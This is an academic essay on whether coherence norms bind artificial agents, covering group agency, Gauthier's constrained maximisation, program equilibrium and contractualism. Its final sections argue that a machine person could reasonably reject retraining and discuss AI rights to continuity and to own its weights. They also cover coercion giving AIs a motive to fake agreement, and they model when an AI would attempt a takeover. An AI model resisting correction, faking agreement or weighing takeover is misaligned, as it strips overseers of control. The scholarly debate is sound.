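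If a similar state appeared when a model detected that its preferences were circular, and suppressing the state stopped the model from correcting them, the state would have the function that a calm passion may have in people. Gibbard could count that as part of accepting a norm, though Véliz would still ask whether the model felt anything.

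## Coherence as a condition of cooperation

An agent that doesn't care about our approval may still need our help. A buyer of boxes needs suppliers, and a supplier won't reserve stock for a buyer whose orders make no sense. So perhaps the norms of coherence bind an agent because it needs others to be able to interpret it, predict it and rely on it.

Mildenberger (2019), in *A reason to be rational*, argues that the reason to be rational is that it makes us interpretable by others. Interpretationism explains why coherence would help. If Tim's beliefs and intentions didn't fit together as he walked to the fridge, nobody could tell that he wanted a beer or fetch him one. The dissertation *The normativity and reasonability of human rationality* treats being rational as a strategy for living among others, and holds that people are rational to the extent that they can understand others and be understood,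 and can give and accept reasons.

Kolodny's two questions also apply here: whether coherence always makes an agent easier to interpret, and whether an agent always has a reason to be easy to interpret. The answer to both seems to be no. Interpreters cope well with small failures of coherence, and a buyer negotiating a price has good reason to hide from suppliers how much it would pay. But a reason for coherence that applies only when an agent depends on others could still cover most of what agents do.

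### What calling a belief irrational does

People also depend on each other for information. In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) uses this dependence to explain why we call beliefs irrational at all. Two well-known cases count against the obvious explanation, that doing so helps us reach the truth. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who doesn't know he is one. Many people call his beliefs irrational, even after hearing that they are nearly always true. Dupe reasons carefully from experiences that an evil demon has faked, and people call his beliefs rational although they are false.

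In Dogramaci's solution, our criticism is aimed at the rule a person follows in forming beliefs. A gambler who thinks that a run of bad luck must soon end doesn't answer the criticism by giving up that belief about tonight's run if he forms the same belief about tomorrow's. Argument rarely changes rules as basic as how much evidence to collect before drawing a conclusion, but disapproval can, because it hurts. Since we all put this pressure on one another, we end up following much the same rules.

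Shared rules make it safe to take someone's word. If you follow the same rules as I do, you will draw the same conclusion from your evidence as I would, so I can adopt your belief without seeing the evidence. We could also trust a clairvoyant like Norman, but only after somebody had checked his visions against the facts. A community that had to check every speaker would learn very little, so it is more efficient to press everyone to follow the same rules.

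This account gives a machine a reason to follow the rules only if it wants others to believe it, and the pressure to follow them works only on something that criticism can change. Dogramaci says the account wouldn't apply to creatures immune to criticism. The buying agent is immune, but a language model isn't, at least while it is being trained on people's ratings of its answers.

The rules also needn't be the ones we use. Dogramaci thinks that many other sets of rules, some of them very alien, would be equally reliable and would serve a community equally well, so we enforce ours by convention. A community of machines could enforce a different set. This would cause trouble only when its members reported their conclusions to us, and then we could treat them as we would treat Norman. Machines are easier to check than people, because what we learn from testing one copy of a model applies to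 all the others.

Reputation is another substitute for shared rules. Jarczewski argues that it is important evidence when we decide whom to believe. *The emergent basis of expert trust* reports simulations in which agents came to defer to the more accurate agents without explicitly reasoning about anyone's track record. This deference increased when agents pooled information about reputations.

Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, object that free riders could exploit Dogramaci's practice by benefiting from everyone else's careful testimony without taking the same care themselves. An artificial agent that millions of people consult, and that nobody can easily check, would be well placed to do this.

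### Groups that have to answer for what they said

Even when agents follow the same rules, their pooled beliefs may not fit together. In Dogramaci's example, early polls support the belief that a woman will win a nomination, and later polls support the belief that a black candidate will. Someone who kept both conclusions but not the polls would expect a black woman to win, which the polls together don't support.

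Groups that vote have a worse version of this problem. They are also a useful comparison for machines, because companies, courts and political parties are agents of a sort, and hardly anyone thinks they have feelings of their own. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a party that decides its policies by majority vote. In March it votes on whether to raise taxes, in June on whether to increase defence spending, and in September on whether to increase all other spending. Suppose the party has three members and has ruled out borrowing, so it can't increase both kinds of spending without raising taxes.

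| | Raise taxes? | More for defence? | More for everything else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Member 2 | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a consistent budget. The first would cut other spending to pay for defence, the second would cut defence to pay for other spending, and the third would raise taxes to pay for both. But the party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. The party can follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and sometimes overrule them.

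If the group chooses consistency, it can let the March and June votes settle the September question, or it can change one of the earlier votes. Either way, a majority loses on some question. The outcome can even go against every member, as in Pettit's example of three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each condition gets two votes out of three, but each worker rejects a different one, so a group that votes on the conditions will make the sacrifice even though all three workers oppose it.

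A better voting system won't solve the problem. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of votes from each member, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way.

Pettit gives two reasons why a group with a purpose must restore consistency when its judgments conflict. Actions based on conflicting judgments can't all advance the same purpose, so the group will be less effective. It also has to present itself as serious about its purpose, or it will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. A party that contradicted itself would be ridiculed. It couldn't avoid this by changing an old commitment whenever a conflict arose, since nobody could then rely on anything it had said.

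Opinion polls may show that the public wants lower taxes and more spending of every kind, but we don't criticise the public for inconsistency, because it has made no commitments and can't answer for any. A political party can make commitments and answer for them, so Pettit counts such groups as persons, though of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". That description fits many AI systems fairly well. If a fleet of buying agents told a supplier in March that it would pay no more, in June that it needed faster delivery and in September that it needed a longer warranty, the supplier could fairly ask which of these it meant. Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, points out that a group with judgments inconsistent in this way fails to give a reason for its decision.

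The example shows that an agent without feelings can be under real pressure to be consistent, but not who has a reason to respond to that pressure. When voters laugh at a party, its members lose their seats, and perhaps only they have a reason to do anything about it. The firm and its buying agent are in a similar position. The pressure also varies with the audience. A party whose supporters would vote for it whatever it said could contradict itself for years, and Pettit allows that groups sometimes live with an inconsistency, openly or secretly. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, doubt that the axioms in List and Pettit's later work on group agency are natural norms for group judgments.

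### When maximising gets in the way

A consistent agent may still be a bad partner. An example in Hume's *Treatise* shows what else cooperation requires. Two men rowing a boat keep time with each other without having promised to, because each gains by keeping the stroke as long as the other does. Hume thinks that property rules, languages and money arise in the same way, through *conventions* that people follow because they see that others do and that everyone benefits.

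Machines can form conventions too. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired language models at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Whole populations settled on a single name, although each model had access only to its own recent rounds. A reward for matching and some memory of what had worked were enough, without any sympathy between the models.

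Hume's other example is harder. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow, but once your corn is in, you have nothing to gain by helping me. I foresee this, so I don't help you, and we both lose our harvests. Game theorists study a version of this problem, the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which both parties choose at once. With the payoffs that the philosopher David Gauthier used in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), you receive:

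| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 1/3 |

Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both reason this way, they get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by cooperating.

Gauthier calls an agent that always takes the higher payoff a *straightforward maximiser*. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Whether constraint pays depends on how well agents can recognise each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. The average payoffs are:

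Constrained: 1/3 + r·p/3 − (1 − r)·q/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2r·q/3

Both kinds start from 1/3, the payoff when everyone defects. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 each time it cooperates with its own kind and loses 1/3 each time someone exploits it. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 from each victim. Constraint pays better when

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, r is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.433 and straightforward ones 0.4. If q rises to 0.3, the averages are 0.417 and 0.433, so constrained maximisers do worse. When only a tenth of the population is constrained, recognition must be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation, so the first few constrained maximisers in a mostly straightforward population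 must be very good at telling the two types apart.

Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier keeps expected utility theory for choices that involve only one rational agent but departs from it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sugden sees no contradiction in this if the payoffs record only what each player would prefer when choosing alone, because that leaves open what the players should do together.

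Standard game theory can fail to tell players what to do even when they want exactly the same thing. In Sugden's example, one footballer is about to pass to another, and each must choose left or right at the same moment. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring, and if both go right, 11 per cent. If they choose differently, they have no chance. Obviously both should go right. But going right is best for each only if the other does so too, and the same is true of going left, so neither can decide by asking what to do given what the other will do. They can decide easily if each asks what *we* should do. Two perfectly coherent maximisers could therefore fail at a task that two muddled players would manage if they were in the habit of going right.

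The usual objection to Gauthier is that even if an agent benefits from being a constrained maximiser, it would still do better to defect when the time comes to cooperate. Resolute choice had the same difficulty, and an engineer can again avoid it by building in the disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers, not a meeting of agents who are all choosing their dispositions rationally. This is a serious criticism of Gauthier's theory of human morality, but it matters less for software, since an agent sent out to trade among programs with fixed rules would be in the first of these situations.

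### Agents that can read each other's code

Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments when defecting would earn them more. A player may believe that if they decided to defect, the other player might find out and defect too. With Gauthier's payoffs, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate unless they discover the defection does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of discovery is a half or more. At exactly a half, defecting brings an even chance of 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3, the same as the payoff from mutual cooperation.

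Programs could be fully transparent to each other, because they can share their source code. If nobody makes mistakes, p is 1 and q is 0, so constrained maximisers do better however few of them there are, as long as they sometimes meet. According to Sobel, Gauthier argued that constrained maximisation is the better disposition for all transparent agents.

The simplest program of this kind, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When two copies are matched, neither can gain from a change to its code, because any change would make the other defect. But the rule is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would end the cooperation.

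In 2014 a group of researchers including Patrick LaVictoire and Mihaly Barasz proposed a sturdier program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, even if they were written quite differently. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

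These results don't carry over directly to language models. Someone who reads a model's code finds billions of numbers and can learn very little from them about whom the model would cheat. An agent would also have to show that the code others are reading is the code it is running. If it can't, others can judge it only by its conduct.

Transparency makes constraint more profitable, but it also makes coherence less necessary for predicting what an agent will do. People assume that a stranger is coherent because they can't observe how the stranger makes decisions. Anyone who can read the buying agent's program knows which contract it will pick from any pair, even if its preferences are circular.

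### Reliable circles and coherent enemies

Even without the code, suppliers could learn the buying agent's habits in an afternoon, because it always makes the same choice from each pair of contracts. Its choice among all three is unpredictable, but an engineer could settle that with a rule such as taking the cheapest, and its pairwise preferences would still be circular. This agent is easier to work with than a buyer whose preferences are transitive on any given day but change every morning.

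Suppliers need a buyer that keeps its contracts. If the agent signs A, cancels it for C and then cancels C for B, suppliers will soon stop answering its messages. An agent that needs boxes has a reason to prevent this, but it could do so by never cancelling, and still keep its circular preferences. The need to cooperate therefore gives an agent a much stronger reason to keep its commitments consistent than to make its preferences transitive. It gives hardly any reason to satisfy completeness or independence, since a supplier doesn't care whether a buyer has ranked contracts that nobody has offered it, or how it ranks lotteries.

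Some of those who rely on an agent would like it to stay incoherent. The broker in the money pump, for example, depends entirely on the buying agent's circular preferences. An agent's predictability makes it useful to others, including those who want to exploit it.

A coherent agent can still be an enemy, as the warehouse system with its prime numbers might be. We can easily interpret it, but we can't cooperate with it if it wants what we want to prevent. We might even be safer if its plans conflicted with one another. Interpreting it helps us bargain with it, for example by offering it pallets of seven in exchange for leaving the sprinklers alone, but only while we have something to offer.

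### Machines as allies

Peter Railton, a moral philosopher who discussed artificial agents in a 2022 lecture at Oxford, thinks that humans and AI systems could form communities of trust. The AI systems would be allies, not persons, and wouldn't need consciousness or moral emotions. But they would have to notice morally relevant features of a situation, such as harm and unfairness, and respond to them well. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton asks how far AI systems could acquire this capacity.

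In the lecture, Railton observes that children too become trustworthy only when they are somewhat independent. Three- and four-year-olds, for example, will resist an adult who tells them to hurt someone. A machine that did whatever its user wanted would serve anyone who got hold of it, so Railton thinks a trustworthy machine must be able to refuse. He accepts that this ability makes the machine more threatening as well as more promising.

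Railton's main example is self-driving cars. Early ones yielded so readily that human drivers pulled out in front of them, and they had to become more assertive. Gauthier's constrained maximiser likewise cooperates only with those it expects to do the same. At a junction where no car has priority, two cars that each pursued only their own advantage could wait indefinitely. Cars also have to deal with drivers who race past a queue and cut in at the front. And cars of one make could cooperate too well, signalling to each other and laying decoys to get their owners all the parking spaces. Railton expects the public would then stop trusting them and demand regulation.

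Railton would start artificial agents with what human infants seem to have: a readiness to cooperate first and withdraw if it goes badly, a willingness to contribute to a group without keeping exact accounts, and some concern for how others fare and what they think. Railton reports that DeepMind researchers found learning agents could sustain a public good as long as they placed at least some value on each other's outcomes. The agents Railton proposes would then learn from how others responded to them, much as people once thought babies learn morality. *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers are arguably already training language models this way.

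Almost nothing in this list is a norm of coherence. Self-driving cars that block a junction may have perfectly coherent preferences but give no weight to letting others go first. A partner has to be coherent enough for others to predict what it will do, but that is a low standard, and meeting it is not enough to make a car trustworthy.

### When one side needs nobody

The agent has this reason to be reliable only if it needs partners. Hume thought justice had a similar limit. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. Hume thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no property against us. He says our dealings with them wouldn't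 count as society, which requires some degree of equality, because we would simply command and they would obey.

A sufficiently powerful AI would put us in the position of Hume's weak creatures, and it would lose nothing if we refused to trade or cooperate with it. If it contradicted itself when talking to us, we could complain, but cooperation would give it no reason to correct the contradiction. Hume's creatures could at least hope for kindness, because he thought that human beings feel sympathy for anything that suffers, but nobody has shown that a machine would feel it.

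Very few agents are in this position, though some may think they are. Hume adds that Europeans believed themselves so superior to the peoples of America that they threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. A machine could also overestimate its independence. It might still need people to run power stations, or need other machines that would judge it by how it had treated us. Until it could be sure it would never need anyone, it would have some reason to keep its word. That reason would weaken as the machine grew more powerful, which is when we would most want it to keep its word.

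Railton faces the same problem. The lecture borrows rules of cooperation from Thomas Hobbes, such as seeking peace while there is hope of it and pardoning those who repent, and Railton notes that they apply among agents of roughly equal power. Railton hopes that if one intelligence threatened to dominate the rest, the others, human and artificial, would unite against it. This follows Rousseau's idea that a common enemy gives people a common interest. Railton also doubts that a very intelligent agent would want to dominate, since it could achieve more by drawing on what others have to offer.

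The argument for this last point comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that large groups can judge better than their members. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the voters err independently, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. A single dominant intelligence would lose this advantage, so Railton thinks a world with many independent minds would be better run, even by that intelligence's own standards.

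However, the mistakes have to be independent. A hundred and one copies of one language model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority might be no more reliable than a single vote. Railton stresses diversity for this reason, and people may be worth keeping as partners partly because we make different mistakes from machines. But this gives a powerful machine a reason to listen to us only as long as it can't get the same variety more easily, for instance by building other machines that disagree with it.

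## Contractualism and what agents may demand of one another

Contractualism is the view that norms bind because the parties subject to them would agree to them or could not reasonably reject them. A machine that needs nobody may have nothing to lose by breaking its word to us, but we could still have a complaint against it, and contractualists base morality on such complaints. In David Gauthier's theory, the parties agree because each expects to gain from the bargain, so the weak can ask for very little. They can ask for more under the theory in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), because Scanlon considers what we can justify to people rather than what they could make us concede.

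### Scanlon's test

On Scanlon's view, an action is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, explains how the test works. We take rival principles for some kind of situation and imagine the lives people would lead if each were in general use. Anyone whose life a principle makes worse has an objection to it. We find the strongest objection to each principle and keep the one whose strongest objection is weakest. People could reasonably reject the others, because an alternative burdens nobody as badly.

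Suppose a piece of equipment falls on Jones in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final and gives him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means cutting off the broadcast for 15 minutes. Jones has a much stronger objection to being left there than any one viewer has to missing part of the match. The viewers can't add their objections together, because Scanlon lets people object only on the basis of their own lives. So we must rescue Jones, however many people are watching.

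Under contractualism, a principle fails if someone could reasonably reject it, even if nobody actually objects. Some people are so modest that they put up with bad treatment, but they could still reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. The grounds for rejection are general ones, such as bodily harm or being unable to rely on what others promise, and don't depend on anyone's particular tastes. Nobody may reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong actions, because the test is supposed to explain what makes actions wrong.

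### The rational and the reasonable

John Rawls held that the parties to an agreement need to be both rational and reasonable. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) explain in *Artificial Persons*, *rational* agents have ends of their own and pursue them effectively, while *reasonable* agents propose fair terms and keep to them. A firm that hides a penalty clause in small print may be rational, but it isn't reasonable. An agent that was only reasonable would have no ends of its own to bargain for.

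Norms of coherence belong with the rational, and contractualists usually take that side for granted. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls simply stipulates that the parties have coherent preferences among their options. He needs this, because a party that preferred principle P to Q, Q to R and R to P would want to replace whichever principle the others chose. But it means that we can't easily use the agreement to explain why coherence has authority:

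1. Suppose that a norm of coherence has authority over agents because rational parties would agree to it.
2. The parties count as rational, in the sense the argument needs, only if they already satisfy that norm.
3. If we require them to satisfy it because it has authority, we have assumed what we set out to show.
4. If we merely stipulate that they satisfy it, an agent that doesn't satisfy it can ask why the agreement of such parties should matter to it.

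This doesn't undermine Rawls's argument, since he wanted to derive principles of justice, not transitivity. Scanlon's test is less vulnerable because it relies more on burdens than on preferences. Someone with circular preferences about holidays can still object to a broken leg. But the test does require that the *strength* of objections not be circular. If the objection to P were stronger than that to Q, the objection to Q stronger than that to R, and the objection to R stronger than that to P, people could reject all three principles.

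Scanlon excluded wrongness from the grounds for rejecting a principle, and we can avoid part of the circularity by excluding irrationality too. Nobody could then reject a principle merely because it permits circular preferences. They would have to cite some effect of those preferences on their own lives.

### Southwood's deliberators

Nicholas Southwood, who also argued that the demands of rationality come from an agent's own standpoint, thinks the parties in Scanlon's theory add nothing substantive to it, because they only recognize reasons that existed before any agreement. In *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010), he starts instead from the norms that people take for granted when they deliberate together. In his view, morality is the common code we would agree to live by if we followed those norms perfectly.

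A review of Southwood's *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* sorts the norms into three kinds. Communicative norms require people to be sincere, share what they know and listen. Discursive norms require them to argue their case and aim for consensus. Reflective norms require them to examine their own commitments and try to make them consistent.

This helps with morality, because none of these norms specifies which actions are right. It helps less with coherence, because the reflective norms already require consistency. Still, they require less than Rawls does of his parties. Southwood's deliberators can arrive with incoherent commitments as long as they work on them, and none of the three kinds of norm includes independence or completeness. The deliberators might then agree on stricter standards for particular jobs, and those standards, unlike the consistency requirement, would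 come from the agreement.

The demand to work towards consistency must get its authority from elsewhere. Southwood says we can't help seeing ourselves as deliberators who share authority with others and answer to them. The review objects that people also see themselves as parents, citizens and professionals, and may rationally care more about those roles. An agent that never deliberates with anyone, such as the buying agent, takes none of these norms for granted.

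The review also gives reasons to doubt that deliberators would settle on a single code, one being that their conclusions may depend on the order in which they consider things. Language models as sensitive to order as those Wasson and colleagues tested might agree on one code if the first speaker began with privacy and on another if they began with safety.

### What patients could demand of a hospital's system

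A contractualist can make a better case for coherence by starting from the people affected by a machine's decisions. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide who gets the next free operating slot. The system compares patients two at a time on pain, time spent waiting and the danger of delay, and prefers whoever is worse off on two of the three. It ranks Ann ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Cal and Cal ahead of Ann.

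When all three are waiting, the result depends on which pair the system compares first. If it compares Ann with Ben and then the winner with Cal, Cal gets the slot. If it starts with Ben and Cal, Ann gets it, and if it starts with Cal and Ann, Ben does. Suppose Cal gets it and Ann asks why. The hospital can say that Cal was worse off than Ann on two counts. But Ben was worse off than Cal on two counts, so the hospital has no reason it could give all three.

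We can put three principles through Scanlon's test:

| Principle | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Hospitals may use systems whose priorities nobody can state or rely on | A patient in pain waits longer because of the order of a list, and can't plan or contest the decision |
| Hospitals may use such systems only if they can state the priorities and patients can rely on them | Someone has to pay for testing and repairs |
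| Hospitals may not use such systems at all | A patient whom a good system would have treated this month waits until spring |

The objection to the middle principle is the weakest, provided the testing isn't ruinously expensive, so nobody could reasonably reject it. The argument relies not on irrationality but on the inability to count on others, which Scanlon lists among the general grounds for objecting. It also fits the idea behind his theory, because nobody can authorise priorities that nobody can state, and contractualists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, want us to treat each person according to a principle she could be said to have authorised herself.

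Scanlon's theory adds something here, although a critic might say that the agreement is unnecessary. Waiting in pain because of the order of a list is bad, and that seems enough to condemn the system. Suikkanen quotes Simon Blackburn making this complaint about the theory in general. In this case, the theory lets us identify the people to whom the hospital owes an explanation and weigh their complaints against the cost of repairs.

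### How little coherence this requires

The hospital could meet the demand without removing the circle in its comparisons. It could announce that whenever a circle arises, the patient who has waited longest goes first, or that staff will draw lots. Patients would then know how the system works, and the hospital could give all of them the same explanation. So patients can demand a procedure that the hospital can explain and that works as described. They can demand transitive preferences only when nothing else would provide such a procedure.

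They have no general complaint against incomplete preferences either. A system that leaves two patients unranked and asks a surgeon may be easier to justify than one that ranks everybody. Scanlon's test can even conflict with maximising expected utility. Suikkanen discusses an example of Johann Frick's in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them all one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. If full health is worth 1, life with a paralysed leg 0.9 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected utility of 0.999 for each child and the first 0.9. But about a thousand children will die if we choose the second, and death is a stronger objection than a paralysed leg, so Scanlon's test seems to favour the first. Contractualists can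 avoid this by comparing the children's prospects before anyone has the vaccine, but then they have to argue for comparing prospects rather than the lives that result.

The hospital also owes this duty *to* somebody. As Darwall explains in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, people's interests matter to a contractualist because they give those people grounds for rejecting principles. If the hospital's system ranked paintings in a circle while it was idle, nobody's life would be worse, and nobody would have grounds to complain. I can't object that the world contains one more irrational machine, because that doesn't burden me.

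The buying agent affects fewer people, and less seriously. Suppliers who set aside stock for contracts that the agent then cancels could reasonably reject a principle that let firms use such buyers. Once the firm stops the agent from cancelling, the suppliers have no complaint, even though the agent's preferences are still circular. The firm may have a complaint against whoever sold it the software. If no broker turns up and nobody loses anything, no one can demand that the agent change its preferences.

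In each case, the duty falls on the people who built or deployed the system. The firm therefore has a reason to repair the buying agent, but the agent has a reason of its own only if it can owe something to suppliers.

### Machines that carry out other people's agreements

An artificial agent can be the subject of an agreement without being a party to it. People might agree on rules for buying agents, as they do for lifts, without needing to consult the agents. In a more ambitious version, the agent would work out for itself what the people it affects would agree to.

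Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose building AI systems this way. Bringing everyone together to negotiate is usually too slow, so the system would choose from a set of cheaper substitutes. It could simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or apply a rule that sums up earlier agreements. One way to define the ideal agreement, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. If two people could gain 4 each, the product is 16. If one could gain 7 and the other 1, the total is the same but the product is only 7, so the equal split is better. The system should then pick the method m that maximises

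E[ Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method arrives at, Δuᵢ is person i's gain, C is the cost of using the method, and E means the expected value. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile when it should improve the result by more than it costs.

The researchers tried a simple form of this on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague it can't reach. In half the cases, the best outcome for everyone required breaking a common rule. Models told to follow rules used few words but did badly on these hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation wrote the most and got nearly everything right. Models told to choose their own method came in between, usually applying rules to the easy cases and negotiating over the hard ones. However, the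 researchers wrote the cases themselves and graded the answers against what an ideal bargain would recommend, which gave the simulated negotiation an advantage.

The proposal assumes coherence in two places. Its formula needs a utility for each person, and someone whose preferences among the possible arrangements are circular has none. The formula also requires the system to maximise an expected value, but the proposal doesn't argue that the system has any reason to do so. This is not a defect, because Levine and colleagues are offering a design, and an engineer may choose coherence as a feature without showing that it binds the machine.

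### Those who cannot agree

Contractualists already face a similar problem with animals. A dog can't assess principles, so on a common view of reasons it has no reason to reject a principle that allows people to boil dogs alive. Dog lovers could reject it, but then the cruelty would be wrong because it upsets them, when surely it is wrong because of what happens to the dog. The same difficulty arises for infants and for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Scanlon considers letting a trustee object on behalf of those who can't. Rawls says that we owe animals compassion, but that justice applies only between persons.

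A trustee can speak for a dog because we know what is bad for dogs. A trustee for the buying agent wouldn't know what to say, because losing credits is bad for the firm and nothing suggests that deletion would be bad for the agent. Language models, unlike dogs, can discuss terms at length, but it is unclear whether anything is good or bad for them.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think arguments about whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency have become practically useless. They would instead ask how far we should include machines in practices such as holding someone responsible. A machine could then be partly included. For example, a supplier might negotiate with a firm's buying system and demand explanations from it, while the firm remained liable for the contracts. This seems sensible for running a business, but treating a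 system as answerable doesn't by itself give it a reason to meet the supplier's demands for explanation.

Full parties also pose a risk that mere subjects don't. Podschwadek (2017) argues in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* that an artificial agent able to endorse moral rules for their own sake could also decline to endorse them. It might notice that our rules are incomplete and contradict each other, and stop using them as a guide. A machine that cared more about consistency than we do would have more occasions to stop following our rules.

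### Artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (July 2026) argue that a machine could be a party even if it felt nothing. They rely on Rawls's account of persons in *Political Liberalism* (1993), on which someone counts as a full and equal member of society if and only if they have two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair principles. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile. They argue that neither power requires feeling.

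Acting *from* principles looks like the harder requirement for a machine, which might only act in accordance with them. One reply is that Rawls wanted to exclude people who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. On this view, the agent must be one that would still comply when it could gain by cheating. We can test this more easily in machines than in people, for example by putting a system in the majority in one vote and the minority in the next. The reply also allows that a component which blocks forbidden actions could play this role. That seems too generous, because a thief doesn't have a sense of justice just because a police officer follows him everywhere to stop him stealing. But the argument could be kept without that example.

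Their weakest premise is that something without feelings can have a good of its own. They point out that an artist may live for art and not care about happiness. But the artist can still be hurt, so the example doesn't show that a life could go well or badly for something that can't feel. They answer that theories of well-being are controversial, and that Rawls wanted an account of persons that people could share whatever theory they held. This rules out adding a requirement of feeling, but many citizens would find it just as controversial to owe justice to a machine that feels nothing. Much depends on this premise, because they accept that we would owe no justification to an agent with no conception of its good.

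They don't think current systems have either power, or that the powers will appear unless someone designs for them. If a machine did have these powers, they would accept it as a person but rethink what persons owe each other, since machines differ from us in what motivates them and in what it takes for them to go on existing.

Such a machine would itself owe other people roughly the reliability that the hospital owes its patients. But it wouldn't have to be coherent throughout, because a conception of the good can contain inconsistencies and still count as one. It could also make demands of others. Suppose its makers wanted to retrain it to remove a harmless circularity from its preferences about music. If the retraining would set back things it cared about, it could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this, just as people could reject compulsory treatment for an inconsistent taste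 in holidays.

### A contract with a stronger party

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes an actual agreement between people and AI systems. Sekatskaya argues that we currently tell capable systems to adopt our values or face modification or deletion. This gives a system that wants to preserve itself and can respond to reasons a motive to fake agreement, and we can't indefinitely control something faster and cleverer than we are. Sekatskaya would therefore offer such systems legal personhood with at least two rights. A right to continuity would make deleting a system a crime, and property rights would let it own its weights and the computers it runs on. In return, it would obey the law, pay taxes and contribute to the economy.

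Here too, an agent must be coherent before it can enter into an agreement. Sekatskaya requires future digital agents to have a stable personality that carries their beliefs and intentions through time, and without something like this nobody could hold them to an agreement. A system that did enter into one could take on a more specific duty. For example, if it promised suppliers that it would publish its ranking and stick to it, they could complain of a broken promise when its choices formed a cycle.

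The weakest premise is that a much stronger party would still gain by keeping the agreement. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI system, a failed one is worth nothing, and living under our control is worth 40. The system will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the new rights make peaceful life worth 70, the chance has to be above 70 per cent, which is the improvement Sekatskaya wants. But a system that owns its computers and that nobody may lawfully delete is also more likely to succeed, and its chance rises as it becomes more capable.

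Sekatskaya replies that conflict would endanger the power stations and chip factories that AI systems need, and that other AI systems would help stop a rebel. The first point loses its force once machines can run the factories, which Sekatskaya admits might happen. The second gives AI systems a reason to make an agreement with each other, but they could leave humans out of it.

Sekatskaya's best hope is that AI systems will come to share some of our values and choose to keep them, just as most of us would refuse a pill that made us enjoy killing babies, even if we were paid to take it. Such a system would have a reason to treat us well however powerful it became. But that reason would come from what it already cared about, and it would have it even without any agreement.
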